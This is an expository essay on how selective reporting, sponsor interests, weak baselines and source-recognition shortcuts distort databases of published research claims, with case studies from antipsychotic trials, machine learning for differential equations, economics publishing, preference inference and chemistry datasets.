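Suppose an extractor records only which drug did better. The two trials become "olanzapine is better than risperidone" and "risperidone is better than olanzapine", which seem to contradict each other. If the database also records the sponsor, that is the only field that can explain the disagreement. A model trained on such rows could predict results better by learning that the sponsor's drug tends to win, whereas a model that also had the doses and outcomes could learn something about the drugs. Simplifying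 the claims can therefore make the researchers' interests more useful for prediction.

Clozapine, an older drug in the same group, shows how much a comparison can depend on the dose. Heres and colleagues found that several trials had kept its average dose below 400 mg a day, even though doses of 600 or 900 mg had worked well in patients other drugs had not helped. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later found clozapine superior to risperidone at doses above 400 mg. Without the dose field, a database would mix trials that used doses above and below 400 mg.

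A reader also needs to know which doses are comparable, and usually has to find that information elsewhere. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* describes a dispute over CATIE, a trial of several antipsychotics in which olanzapine did relatively well. Patients on olanzapine took an average of 20.1 mg a day. Those on ziprasidone took an average of 112.8 mg, about 30% less than the equivalent dose of 160 mg.

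Heres and colleagues found other design choices that a short record would miss. A slow build-up to the full dose can make a drug look weak in a brief trial, and a trial may admit patients who have already failed to improve on the rival drug. Some reports left out very likely side effects, such as weight gain with olanzapine. Researchers sometimes published one trial several times under different first authors without clearly citing the original. A pooled database could count these reports as independent evidence unless each row included a trial identifier.

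### Sponsors that expect to win

A company might win most of its trials because it tests drugs it has good reason to think are better. Companies usually run several smaller trials before paying for a large one, so they can drop weaker candidates early. Flacco and colleagues list this as one of four possible explanations for their results. The others are that companies run more rigorous trials, that they choose rival drugs and trial designs that favour their products, and that they leave unfavourable trials unpublished. Flacco and colleagues say nobody can yet tell how much each one contributes.

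Pooled data support the companies' defence in some cases. The meta-analysis of antipsychotics combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. On its main measure, the change in total symptom scores, olanzapine was more effective than risperidone, so Lilly may have been right to expect a win. Risperidone outperformed quetiapine and ziprasidone, so Janssen also had grounds for confidence against some rivals.

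This defence is weaker when both manufacturers test the same pair of drugs. If olanzapine is better overall, Janssen's trials comparing it with their own drug, risperidone, should mostly have favoured olanzapine. But Heres and colleagues found that conclusions about the same two drugs changed with the sponsor. They had only a few trials of each pair, but such reversals are better evidence of design or reporting choices than a high overall success rate, which good drugs could produce by themselves.

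Both companies could still have been right about different outcomes. A company that knows its drug causes little weight gain can run a trial focused on weight and will probably win without any trick. Heres and colleagues question such trials, because patients should be randomized only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment would help them more. The choice of outcome still suggests which of the drug's strengths the sponsor already believed in and wanted to demonstrate.

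Heres and colleagues could not show that any of the design choices had changed a trial's result. They call most of the choices subtle and don't think they reflect deliberate attempts to mislead. They say someone would have to repeat the trial with a better dose to find out how much a weak dose mattered.

### Weak baselines in machine learning

A comparison is much easier to repeat when it consists of running software. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, repeated comparisons from research that uses neural networks to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid change across space and time. Conventional solvers can be slow, so researchers usually promote neural networks as a faster way to get a good enough answer. The conventional solver that a neural network is compared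 with is called the baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracies at equal speed. A conventional solver typically divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Without this rule, running a conventional solver on a coarse grid would count as a breakthrough over running the same solver on a fine one. The second rule is to use a baseline that is efficient for the equation being solved, since some solvers are orders of magnitude faster than others.

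The reviewers found 76 articles on fluid-related equations that claimed to beat a conventional solver. They judged that 60 of these (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, 2 were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speed-up is a warning sign. These judgements depend on the reviewers' expertise, but the reviewers gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure.

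McGreivy and Hakim also redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The conventional solver then beat the neural network in seven of them. The speed-up reported in the review's most-cited article fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times. Another method went from 24 times faster than its baseline to 10 times slower. They concentrated on highly cited articles with relatively simple equations, so these ten can't be used to estimate how many of the other claims would fail.

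The original claims could still be true as stated, since a network may really be 1,000 times as fast as a particular solver on a particular grid. To judge such a claim, a reader needs the grid size, the errors of both methods to check the first rule, and the solver's name to check the second. If the solver isn't named, "1,000 times faster than a standard method" could describe either a major advance or a comparison with a weak solver.

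The comparisons in a database can also depend on which part of the article the extractor reads. Three articles reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and one with a stronger baseline in the results or an appendix. A database built from abstracts would contain only the comparison with the weaker baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim then looked at physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be much slower than conventional solvers at this kind of problem. They compared a random sample of 60 articles that used these networks on fluid-related equations with the 76 articles that claimed their method outperformed conventional solvers.

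| | Articles claiming to beat a conventional solver | Articles using physics-informed networks |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 76 | 60 |
| Compared speed or cost in the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |

Only seven of the 60 articles made the comparison anywhere in their text. In a claim database, an empty speed field would therefore be a clue that a method is slow. This only works if the database groups claims by article and records empty fields, because a pooled list contains only the comparisons that authors made.

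McGreivy and Hakim interpret the gap as outcome reporting bias, though they acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove it. Some authors may have left out the comparison because everyone in the field already knew the answer. Weak baselines can also have innocent causes. Machine-learning researchers often lack expertise in conventional solvers, and even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation. McGreivy and Hakim blame this lack of knowledge along with career incentives, and stress that many of the researchers meant well.

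Their search ended in April 2023, so the 79% figure may not hold for newer work. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) found evidence of a related problem in another area of machine learning, models that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. More data should make such models more accurate, or at least no worse, but in the published studies accuracy fell as sample size rose.

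Saidi and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers tuning their models on the data they later use to test them, and partly to the selective publication of high scores. Both inflate accuracy most in small samples. From the published scores, they estimated that models can detect schizophrenia from brain scans with about 73% accuracy (confidence interval 70% to 81%). A later study of 1,100 people reported 80%, within that range. For autism, they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), but a study of 1,026 people reported only 75%, so the correction doesn't always work. It also requires the sample size, and readers couldn't detect the pattern from a record that contained only the accuracy.

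## Whose intention the pattern shows

A cluster of P values just below 0.05, a switched outcome or a weak baseline suggests that somebody has selected the claims. To infer an intention, we need to know who selected them and what they aimed to achieve. Published claims are poor evidence of either, because different people with different aims can produce the same database rows.

### Many filters, one record

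In the earlier example of 1,000 studies of treatments that do nothing, the journal did all the filtering and published 95 of the 950 null results. But other people also handle a result before it reaches a claim database. Authors decide whether to submit it, a funder may have the right to hold it back, and the database's curators decide which journals and which kinds of claim to include. Suppose that significant results always get through. The 95 null results could then have survived in any of these ways:

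| Who holds back null results | Authors submit | Funder allows | Journal accepts | Curators include | Null results in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95 |
| Funder | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 95 |
| Journal | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 95 |
| Curators | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 95 |
| Everyone, to some extent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 95 |

The publication probability that Andrews and Kasy estimate combines all these rates, so their methods would give the same answer for every row. A formatting rule, such as requiring a standard error, can also remove null results, even if the curators have no view about them.

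### One journal's rejected manuscripts

To tell whether a pattern reflects authors' intentions or editors', one needs the manuscripts that editors rejected. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, obtained them from the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading applied economics journal that accepts about 6% of submissions. They sampled papers submitted between 2013 and 2018 and kept those that used an experiment or a similar design to isolate cause and effect. This left 171 papers rejected by an editor without review (a "desk rejection"), 210 rejected after review, and 162 accepted. For the accepted papers, the team had both the first and final drafts. They collected 20,206 test statistics from the main results tables.

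The papers already had unusually many results just past the 10% and 5% significance thresholds when the journal received them, so its editors and reviewers can't have created this pattern, which economists call bunching. The overall distribution looked much like that of published papers in 25 leading economics journals.

Editors at other journals might have picked out significant results. Authors usually try higher-ranked journals first, so many of these papers had probably been reviewed before. Brodeur and colleagues reply that such selection would have left the *Journal of Human Resources* with too few borderline significant results, not too many. This is a reasonable answer about which papers arrived, but it doesn't cover papers that authors had revised to satisfy another journal's reviewers.

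The evidence for bunching is also weaker than it looks, because papers round their numbers. An estimate of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010 gives a z of exactly 2, but the unrounded figures could give anything from about 1.86 to 2.16. One of the team's tests looks for a bulge of P values between 0.045 and 0.05, which would arise if authors kept adjusting an analysis until it became significant, but not if a journal simply treated all significant results alike. But rounding also puts results in that range, because a z of exactly 2 means a P value of 0.0455, and 232 of the test statistics had a z of exactly 2. Brodeur and colleagues reran their tests after randomly redrawing each figure from the range that would round to it. The histograms kept their general shape, but only one of the formal tests still detected p-hacking.

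Editors' first decisions seem to have worked against borderline results. Brodeur and colleagues used a caliper test, which compares how many results fall just above and just below a threshold. Near the 10% threshold, results in desk-rejected papers were over 13 percentage points more likely to fall on the significant side than results in papers sent for review. The researchers found no clear difference at the 5% threshold. The editors may have distrusted borderline findings, or they may have rejected weak papers that happened to contain more of them. The researchers couldn't fully separate these explanations, though the gap changed little when they accounted for each paper's editor and research design.

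By contrast, papers that reviewers recommended had more results just past the 5% threshold than papers they wanted to reject, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level in the fullest version of the analysis.

Peer review changed the distribution very little overall. The first and final drafts of accepted papers had similar results, and accepted papers had about as much bunching as rejected ones once the team adjusted for other differences. About 59% of the rejected papers later appeared in other journals. The rest had, if anything, more results just past the 5% threshold, so there was no sign that null results had kept them out of print.

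De Gendre and Salamanca (2025) reanalysed the data in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"* and could reproduce most of these results. They confirmed that desk-rejected papers have more bunching than papers sent for review, and that first and final drafts look alike. The main results held when they randomly deleted small amounts of data, but were sensitive to removing the papers that contributed many estimates and to some technical choices in the tests. The Institute for Replication (I4R) also published a reply, *Response to de Gendre and Salamanca's Comment*, in which Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2026) largely agreed and noted that the underlying editorial data are highly confidential.

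A claim database can't replace those data because it would lack the first drafts, the editors' decisions and the reviewers' scores. It would contain the final drafts of the 162 accepted papers and any rejected papers published elsewhere, with nothing to mark them as rejects. A reader could find bunching in it but couldn't tell whether the bunching arose before or after submission.

### Why authors filter their own results

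If peer review at this journal didn't produce the bunching, authors' decisions are the most likely cause, though this doesn't show that authors care about significance for its own sake. Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed applied economists who had published in leading journals, and 143 of the 561 they invited completed the survey. About 30% said they had dropped a study or decided not to submit it after finding null results in the previous five years. Around half had reported only some of their outcomes or analyses at least once, and about a quarter had changed a hypothesis to fit the results. The true figures may well be higher, since people don't like to admit such things, even anonymously.

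The survey also asked how much statistical significance influences editors and reviewers. The average answer was 8 out of 10. Economists who gave an answer one point higher were about 8 percentage points more likely to have abandoned or withheld a study with null results. This suggests that authors filter their results partly according to what they think editors want.

Researchers may be wrong about what editors want. Brodeur and colleagues say researchers are mistaken to believe that editors strongly prefer significant results, which goes a little further than their data allow. The journal's reviewers did lean towards significant results, and nobody could observe how its editors would have treated the many papers with null results that never reached them. Still, the belief looks exaggerated. In the TESS survey experiments described earlier, journals published null results almost as often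 as strong ones once researchers had written them up.

Authors may also have other audiences in mind. In *Media Stars*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2025) studied three leading health journals and found that results just inside the 5% threshold attracted 60% to 110% more real-world attention than results just outside it. An author hoping for press coverage could therefore drop the same null results as one trying to please reviewers.

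### One pattern that fits several goals

Suppose that trial registrations show that the belcitran team measured both migraine days and pain in four trials. Each time, one outcome significantly favoured belcitran, the other showed no clear difference, and the team published only the significant one. At least three explanations fit:

| | Ambition | Habit | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team wants | A best-selling drug | Could be almost anything | To inform doctors |
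| How it decides what to report | Leaves out whatever might hurt sales | Copies the group's usual table, which lists only significant results | Leaves out null results in the belief that they contain no information |
| If pain were significantly worse with belcitran | Would probably leave it out | Would report it | Would report it |
| If a statistician explained why null results matter | Would go on omitting them | Would go on omitting them | Would start reporting them |

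All three explanations predict the four trials equally well, so four more trials like them wouldn't help distinguish them. A trial in which belcitran made pain worse would be much more useful. Suppose an outsider gives each explanation a one in three chance, and expects an ambitious team to report the bad result 10% of the time and the other teams 90% of the time. If the team reports it, the probability of ambition falls to 5%, and habit and honest error rise to 47% each. Distinguishing those two would then take something like the statistician's visit.

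Observing the team in enough situations could settle this kind of uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that another kind would remain even if we knew what somebody would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour, π, is what comes out when the planner works on the rewards:

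p(R) = π

An observer knows an agent's behaviour, π, and wants to find its goal, R. Without some assumption about the planner, π doesn't rule out any R, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the rewards, and they argue that this favours the wrong explanations. Three very simple ones fit any behaviour:

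- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate value.
- The person dislikes doing exactly what they do, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate value.

Each of these requires a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, because any planner and rewards that fit together generate the behaviour. A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it also has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and when it applies.

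We can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If we reverse every value in R and also make the planner pursue the reverse of the values it is given, the two changes cancel out. A team that wants belcitran to succeed and promotes it skilfully would behave the same as a team that wants belcitran to fail and always picks the worst way of making that happen. The second explanation is absurd, but as a computer program it is hardly longer than the first.

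Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. Alice matches his bet, so whoever has the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her action fits either of these opposite goals because it also depends on who she believes has the better hand.

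Armstrong and Mindermann prove only part of this argument. The reversal and the three simple explanations follow from the definitions, as long as the programming language can express steps such as "reverse the values" briefly. Their claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments about how complicated human biases are. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists find sensible laws even though one can also split the history of the universe into physical laws and starting conditions in many silly ways. Either physicists also rely on something besides simplicity, or simplicity can do more than Armstrong and Mindermann allow.

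The result matters more for judging or helping people than for predicting what they will do. A model that only predicts the belcitran team's next trial could use any explanation that fits, because they all predict the same behaviour. But someone who wants to blame the team for misleading doctors, or to help it achieve its aims, needs to know which explanation is right.

### What assumptions about people can restore

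Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring goals is hopeless. People do it constantly and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already shown how such assumptions can help. They simulated people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. Their program assumes that people choose better options more often, as in the formula for choosing a rival drug, but it allows for two kinds of systematic error. People can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also give in to temptation, which the program models by dividing the value of a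 reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where a larger *k* means a more impatient person. The program then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience best explain a person's route.

In one test, a person ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On her way to the cafe, she took a longer route that avoided the donut shop, which makes sense if she prefers the cafe and knows that she would give in if she walked past the donuts. The program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, although counting visits would suggest that she prefers donuts. A version that didn't allow for temptation gave donuts as her preference and could account for the detour only as a random error.

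Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The comparison also tests only whether the program agrees with human guesses, which could be wrong.

The program rules out perverse explanations by assuming that people choose better options more often. The strength of this tendency (β in the earlier formula) can't be negative. If it could, the three trips would fit someone who hates the cafe and reliably acts against her own wishes just as well as someone who likes it, and the program would have no basis for choosing between the two explanations.

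Knowing more about the person's circumstances narrows the possibilities further. In another experiment, people saw someone walk past a nearby donut shop and end up at a more distant branch. People given no background suggested that he didn't know the nearer shop was open, that he liked the second branch better, or that he had been heading for the cafe and gave in to temptation. A different group learned that he knew the town and saw two earlier trips in which he seemed to prefer the cafe. That group rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

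A similar approach could work for research records. An economist who withholds a null result because she thinks no journal will take it resembles the man who walked past an open shop because he thought it was closed. An observer who assumed her beliefs were accurate would draw the wrong conclusion about editors, and perhaps about her too. Answers like those in the survey of applied economists would help avoid that mistake. But Evans and colleagues tested their method only on short walks through an imaginary town, and they list more realistic applications as a priority for further work.

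### What the records can support

Of the four levels of inference, detecting selection requires the least information. A reader needs claims with estimates and standard errors, preferably with enough digits to keep rounding from creating false clusters. Predicting researchers' choices doesn't require knowing their goals either, because past choices often predict future ones and rival explanations of those choices often lead to the same prediction.

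A reader can attribute claims to a person, group or funder when the claims contain a clue to their source, such as the name of a company's drug. It is harder to tell who selected the results that were published. To show that authors, rather than editors, removed the null results, someone has to add rejected manuscripts to the database, or a list of studies that records which ones the authors never wrote up.

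Claims alone can't establish the goal behind a team's choices. They can make one goal much more likely than its rivals if they are grouped by team and the reader also knows what options the team had, what it believed about the drugs and the journals, and what it did in at least one case where the rival goals would have led to different choices. The reader must also assume that the researchers are reasonably good at pursuing what they want. This assumption is fairly safe for a drug company choosing the dose for an expensive trial, but much less safe for a hurried PhD student copying the layout of a results table from the lab's last paper.

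## What predictive models learn about researchers from chemical and materials records

Chemists already have databases that resemble a pooled claim database. One is ChEMBL, a public collection of measurements from the medicinal chemistry literature. A typical record gives a compound, a protein and the concentration at which the compound acts on that protein. The record contains no praise of the compound or argument for it, but it does include the compound's structure, which somebody had to design.

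Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, recall a meeting at which an experienced chemist recognized some compounds at a glance as Stuart Schreiber's work. They wanted to know whether a model could do the same, and whether models that seem to have learned chemistry rely partly on recognizing who made the compounds. Their title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people who asked the questions. Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a pattern that predicts the right answers in a dataset for a reason other than the one they wanted the model to learn. One image classifier, for instance, recognized photographs of horses by the photographer's watermark.

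### Guessing who made a molecule

Blevins and Quigley linked the molecules in ChEMBL to the authors of the papers that had reported them. They kept the 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules each, and trained a model to name the author from the structure alone:

1. Turn each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which small groups of neighbouring atoms it contains.
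2. Sort the molecules by scaffold (their ring systems and the links between them), and put all the molecules with the same scaffold on the same side of the split between training and test data. This keeps many near-copies of the test molecules out of the training data.
3. Train a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, to assign a probability to each of the 1,815 authors.
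4. Count a guess as correct if it names any of the paper's authors.

| | Correct on first guess | Correct in top 5 | Correct in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using the structure | 27% | 60% | 68% |
| Baseline using only how common each author is | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.33% |

The baseline is very easy to beat. A tougher one would assign each molecule the same authors as the most similar molecule in the training data, but the paper doesn't report one, so it is hard to say how subtle the model's clues are. Blevins and Quigley compared molecules that share an author with molecules that don't, and concluded that a simple measure of structural distance can't explain the result. The scaffold split also gives the model some help, because one paper can report several scaffolds, so its molecules may end up on both sides of the split.

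The results also varied a lot between authors. For some, the model did little better than chance. But it ranked Carrie Haskell-Luevano first for 75.5% of her molecules that it had not trained on. Her most typical molecules are large rings made from unusual amino acids, designed to act on a family of proteins called melanocortin receptors. The figure was 68.1% for Brian Blagg, whose molecules resemble the antibiotic novobiocin and inhibit a protein called Hsp90.

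Blevins and Quigley say the model recognizes "chemist style", but in these two cases it could be recognizing a long-running project. When the model got Haskell-Luevano's molecules wrong, it mostly chose a few other laboratories that make similar peptides, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the subject of the work. Isolating style in the ordinary sense would require comparing laboratories that were working on the same protein at the same time.

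Blevins and Quigley treat each prolific author as a stand-in for a laboratory, usually one led by a senior researcher. They do this because ChEMBL doesn't record who designed a molecule, and a paper's authors often include biologists who designed none of the molecules. They matched authors by surname and initials, which could merge different people with a common name.

### Predicting whether a molecule works from its likely authors

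In the second stage, Blevins and Quigley tested whether these guesses about authorship were enough to predict a molecule's biological activity. They trained a second model to predict whether a molecule was active against a given protein, meaning that it acted on the protein at a concentration of one micromolar or less. The model received only a code for the protein and the molecule's list of 1,815 author probabilities. About a quarter of the molecule–protein pairs were active.

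They scored the models mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen active pair a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive pair. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The table below also shows average precision, which measures how well a model concentrates the active pairs at the top of its ranking. Random guessing gets an average precision about equal to the share of pairs that are active. The figures are means and standard deviations over five random splits of the data.

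| Inputs | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.500 | 0.249 ± 0.036 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 ± 0.043 | 0.288 ± 0.079 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 ± 0.064 | 0.399 ± 0.107 |
| Structure and protein | 0.656 ± 0.067 | 0.430 ± 0.107 |
| Author probabilities, structure and protein | 0.658 ± 0.065 | 0.415 ± 0.111 |

Suppose a new molecule is a large ring of unusual amino acids and the protein is a melanocortin receptor. The first model might assign a high probability to Haskell-Luevano because of the molecule's structure. In the training data, molecules with a high probability for her were often active against melanocortin receptors. The second model could use that association as a shortcut and predict "active" without any rule about how the molecule fits into the receptor.

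The author model and the structure model have nearly the same AUROC. The gap of 0.004 is much smaller than the variation between splits. But Blevins and Quigley deliberately chose a simple structure model, which ranks a random active pair above a random inactive one only about 66% of the time. A better chemical model might far outperform the author model.

The author probabilities may also have been unrealistically accurate. The paper describes training one author classifier, then making new random splits for the activity model. If that is what happened, the classifier had probably already trained on many of the molecules in the activity model's test data, labeled with their real authors. Its guesses would be better for those molecules than for one that nobody had published yet.

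It is also unclear how much of the score comes from the protein alone. The results list the protein code as part of the molecular weight baseline, in which case the code adds very little by itself. But the appendix describes that baseline as using only molecular weight. If the appendix is right, no baseline measured how far a model could get just by learning that some proteins have more active compounds than others. Blevins and Quigley say a check with shuffled proteins supports their interpretation, but they don't show its results.

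They also have a commercial interest in the answer. According to Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*, they founded Leash Bio, which builds its own large datasets of how small molecules interact with proteins. Such a company benefits from evidence that public data misleads models. They have released their code and processed data, so others can check the result.

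### What the author probabilities contain

Another of Blevins and Quigley's experiments suggests that they go too far in saying the activity model "never sees molecular structure at all". They trained a simple linear model to use the author probabilities to predict each of a random selection of entries in a 512-entry version of the molecular fingerprint. The median AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was about 0.9, so the author probabilities are usually enough to make a good guess at whether a molecule contains a particular group of atoms.

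The author probabilities describe a molecule by how much it resembles the work of each of 1,815 laboratories. They are partly social information and partly a compressed description of the molecule's structure. Similarly, if a witness rated how much a stranger resembles each of 1,815 famous people, a good artist could draw a recognizable portrait from the ratings, even without a description of the stranger's nose or chin.

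Both models had a good deal of structural information, so the near-tie doesn't show that knowing who made a molecule is as useful as knowing its structure. Blevins and Quigley instead think public datasets cover such a narrow range of chemistry that recognizing whose work a molecule resembles is enough to determine much of its structure. Their experiment fits both interpretations.

Adding the author probabilities to the structure barely improved the AUROC, but we would expect this under either interpretation because Blevins and Quigley computed the probabilities from the structure.

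Two more experiments could separate the social information from the chemical. One would replace the 1,815 authors with 1,815 groups of similar molecules, ignoring who made them. If the predictions stayed just as good, authorship would have added nothing beyond chemical similarity. The other would give the activity model the real authors instead of the guessed ones, because a name doesn't contain a hidden description of the particular molecule. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* reports neither experiment, but a later study of materials includes a version of the second.

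### Five materials datasets

Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, looked for the same shortcut in five datasets, most of which software had extracted from published papers. That makes them close relatives of the claim databases that neutral extraction would produce. For each dataset, Jablonka trained three models:

- a direct model, which predicts a material's property from a chemical description of the material;
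- a metadata model, which uses the same description to predict the paper's authors, journal and year of publication;
- a proxy model, which predicts the property from the metadata model's guesses and nothing else.

If the proxy model does as well as the direct one, a good score is no longer evidence that the direct model has learned chemistry, because it might be recognizing the source instead.

Two of the datasets concern metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. These frameworks are often named after the laboratories that made them. UiO-66, for example, is named after the University of Oslo. The models didn't receive these names and had to work from the structure.

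| Material and property | Entries | How the proxy model did |
|---|---|---|
| Metal-organic frameworks: among the 10% most heat-resistant? | 3,131 | accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 for the direct model |
| Perovskite solar cells: among the 10% most efficient? | 4,753 | accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 for the direct model |
| Metal-organic frameworks: does the structure survive removal of the solvent? | 2,179 | accuracy 0.655, better than the baseline but worse than the direct model |
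| Light-emitting molecules for displays: wavelength | 2,119 | error between those of the direct model and the baseline |
| Batteries: capacity | 33,701 | no better than always guessing the average |

The first two results, which look like the strongest evidence for the shortcut, rely on accuracy, a poor measure for this kind of question. A model that always predicts "no" would be right about 90% of the time, because nine in ten materials fall outside the top 10%. The proxy models' scores of 0.901 and 0.900 are no better.

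Jablonka's baseline hides this problem because it guesses at random, in proportion to how common each answer is, instead of always predicting "no". It predicts "yes" a tenth of the time, so its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a score of 0.90 looks impressive by comparison.

For the metal-organic frameworks, the direct model learned something, since 0.923 is clearly above 0.90. On this measure, the proxy model captured only about 4% of that improvement (0.001 out of 0.023). For the perovskites, neither model beat a constant "no", but they could still have learned something that accuracy doesn't show. If a model picks ten materials out of a hundred and five of them are in the top ten, it makes five false alarms and five misses, so it scores 0.90, the same as a model that never picks anything.

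Other measures are more informative than accuracy because they penalize a model for failing to find the top materials. Jablonka reports that the proxy model's success at predicting heat resistance shrinks or disappears under a different measure, or when the models have to predict the breakdown temperature itself. For perovskites, too, the size of the effect depends on the measure. The paper still describes the shortcut as strong in some of the top-10% tasks, which is hard to justify from the accuracy scores.

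The result for solvent removal is less dramatic but more convincing. The proxy model beat the simple baselines on every measure Jablonka tried, and came close to the direct model on some, such as precision.

For the light-emitting molecules, Jablonka also trained a proxy model on the papers' real authors, journals and years, a comparison missing from *Clever Hans in Chemistry*. It did about as well as the proxy model trained on guesses. Real bibliographic details can't contain a compressed description of each molecule, so in this dataset the source seems to help predict the wavelength, though less than the chemistry does, since the direct model had a smaller error.

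Even here, the proxy models may be using the year of publication rather than the authors. The metadata model predicted the year to within about two years in the solvent data. If solar cells improve over time, recognizing a recent recipe is enough to predict a high efficiency, and that would reveal nothing about what any particular group wanted.

Jablonka mostly divided the data at random, which makes sources easier to recognize than the scaffold split does. If one paper describes ten similar materials, about nine of them will be in the training data when the model is tested on the tenth. Part of the metadata models' success may therefore come from matching materials to near-copies from the same paper.

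In the battery data, the metadata model still predicted authors, journals and years better than chance, though its performance on authors was mediocre. Its outputs were useless for predicting capacity. A shortcut therefore requires both that sources differ in the property being predicted and that the model identify them well enough to use the difference. Jablonka's experiment does not show which of these conditions failed.

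### Models that learn popular recipes

Chemists also choose how to carry out a reaction, and a model can learn those choices without identifying who made them. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) studied the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, which uses a palladium catalyst to join two molecular fragments and requires the chemist to pick a base and a solvent. They collected 16,748 published examples and trained neural networks to predict both choices from the starting materials. They compared these networks with a popularity baseline, which ignores the starting materials and always suggests whatever chemists have used most often.

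| What the model predicts | Popularity baseline | Best basic neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Base (7 classes), first guess | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| Solvent (6 classes), first guess | 29.8% | 51.7% |
| Solvent (6 classes), top 3 guesses | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Solvent (13 classes), first guess | 29.7% | 43.3% |

Beker and colleagues conclude that the networks did not do significantly better than a popularity baseline. That is fair for the bases, where carbonates dominate the literature, but it seems too harsh for the solvents, where the network's top prediction was right far more often than the baseline's. The network had learned something about which solvents chemists use with which starting materials.

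The team also tested whether models could predict which conditions work better, not just which ones chemists use. They found 316 pairs of published reactions that had the same starting materials but different conditions, and whose yields differed by more than 10%. (The yield is the share of the possible product that a chemist obtains.) A model that had learned the chemistry should pick the higher-yielding reaction in each pair, while random guessing would be right half the time. The popularity baseline was right in 43.7% of the pairs. Three models from earlier research scored 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3%.

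Among those models, the contrast is clearest in Rel-GAT, which learned to predict chemists' choices reasonably well but learned almost nothing about which choices were good. Its first guess at the base and solvent chemists had used was right 39.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the popularity baseline, but it did no better than chance at picking the better of two sets of conditions.

Models that Beker and colleagues trained to predict yields directly had a similar problem. Their average error was about 16 percentage points, about the same as from guessing the average yield of 77% for every reaction. The models also predicted that switching from the worst conditions to the best would change the yield by only 5 to 10 points, while experiments typically show a difference of 20 to 30.

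The team suspects that chemists look up a reaction, copy the most common recipe and publish the result, which makes that recipe more common still. Chemists may also use whatever solvent is on the shelf or whatever their laboratory has always used. These explanations are plausible and fit the evidence from the amine experiments that popular ingredients aren't necessarily better. But the team couldn't test them because the dataset didn't record what each laboratory had on its shelves. Missing data could produce the same result, because chemists seldom publish the conditions that failed, and a model can't learn to avoid failures that are missing from its training data.

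The solvent predictions may also depend partly on recognizing laboratories, though nobody seems to have tested this. If starting materials reveal who is likely to be working with them, as the ChEMBL results suggest, a model could infer the laboratory and predict its usual solvent.

Two studies of another common reaction, the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, support the distinction between habit and performance. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* compared the ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst and adjust its behaviour) recommended in an analysis of the literature with those that performed best in its own experiments. Across all the reaction types, the two sets of top-three recommendations had only one choice in common. Several widely used ligands, including triphenylphosphine and XPhos, ranked low. However, some of the ligands recommended from the literature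 were tested in too few experiments to judge.

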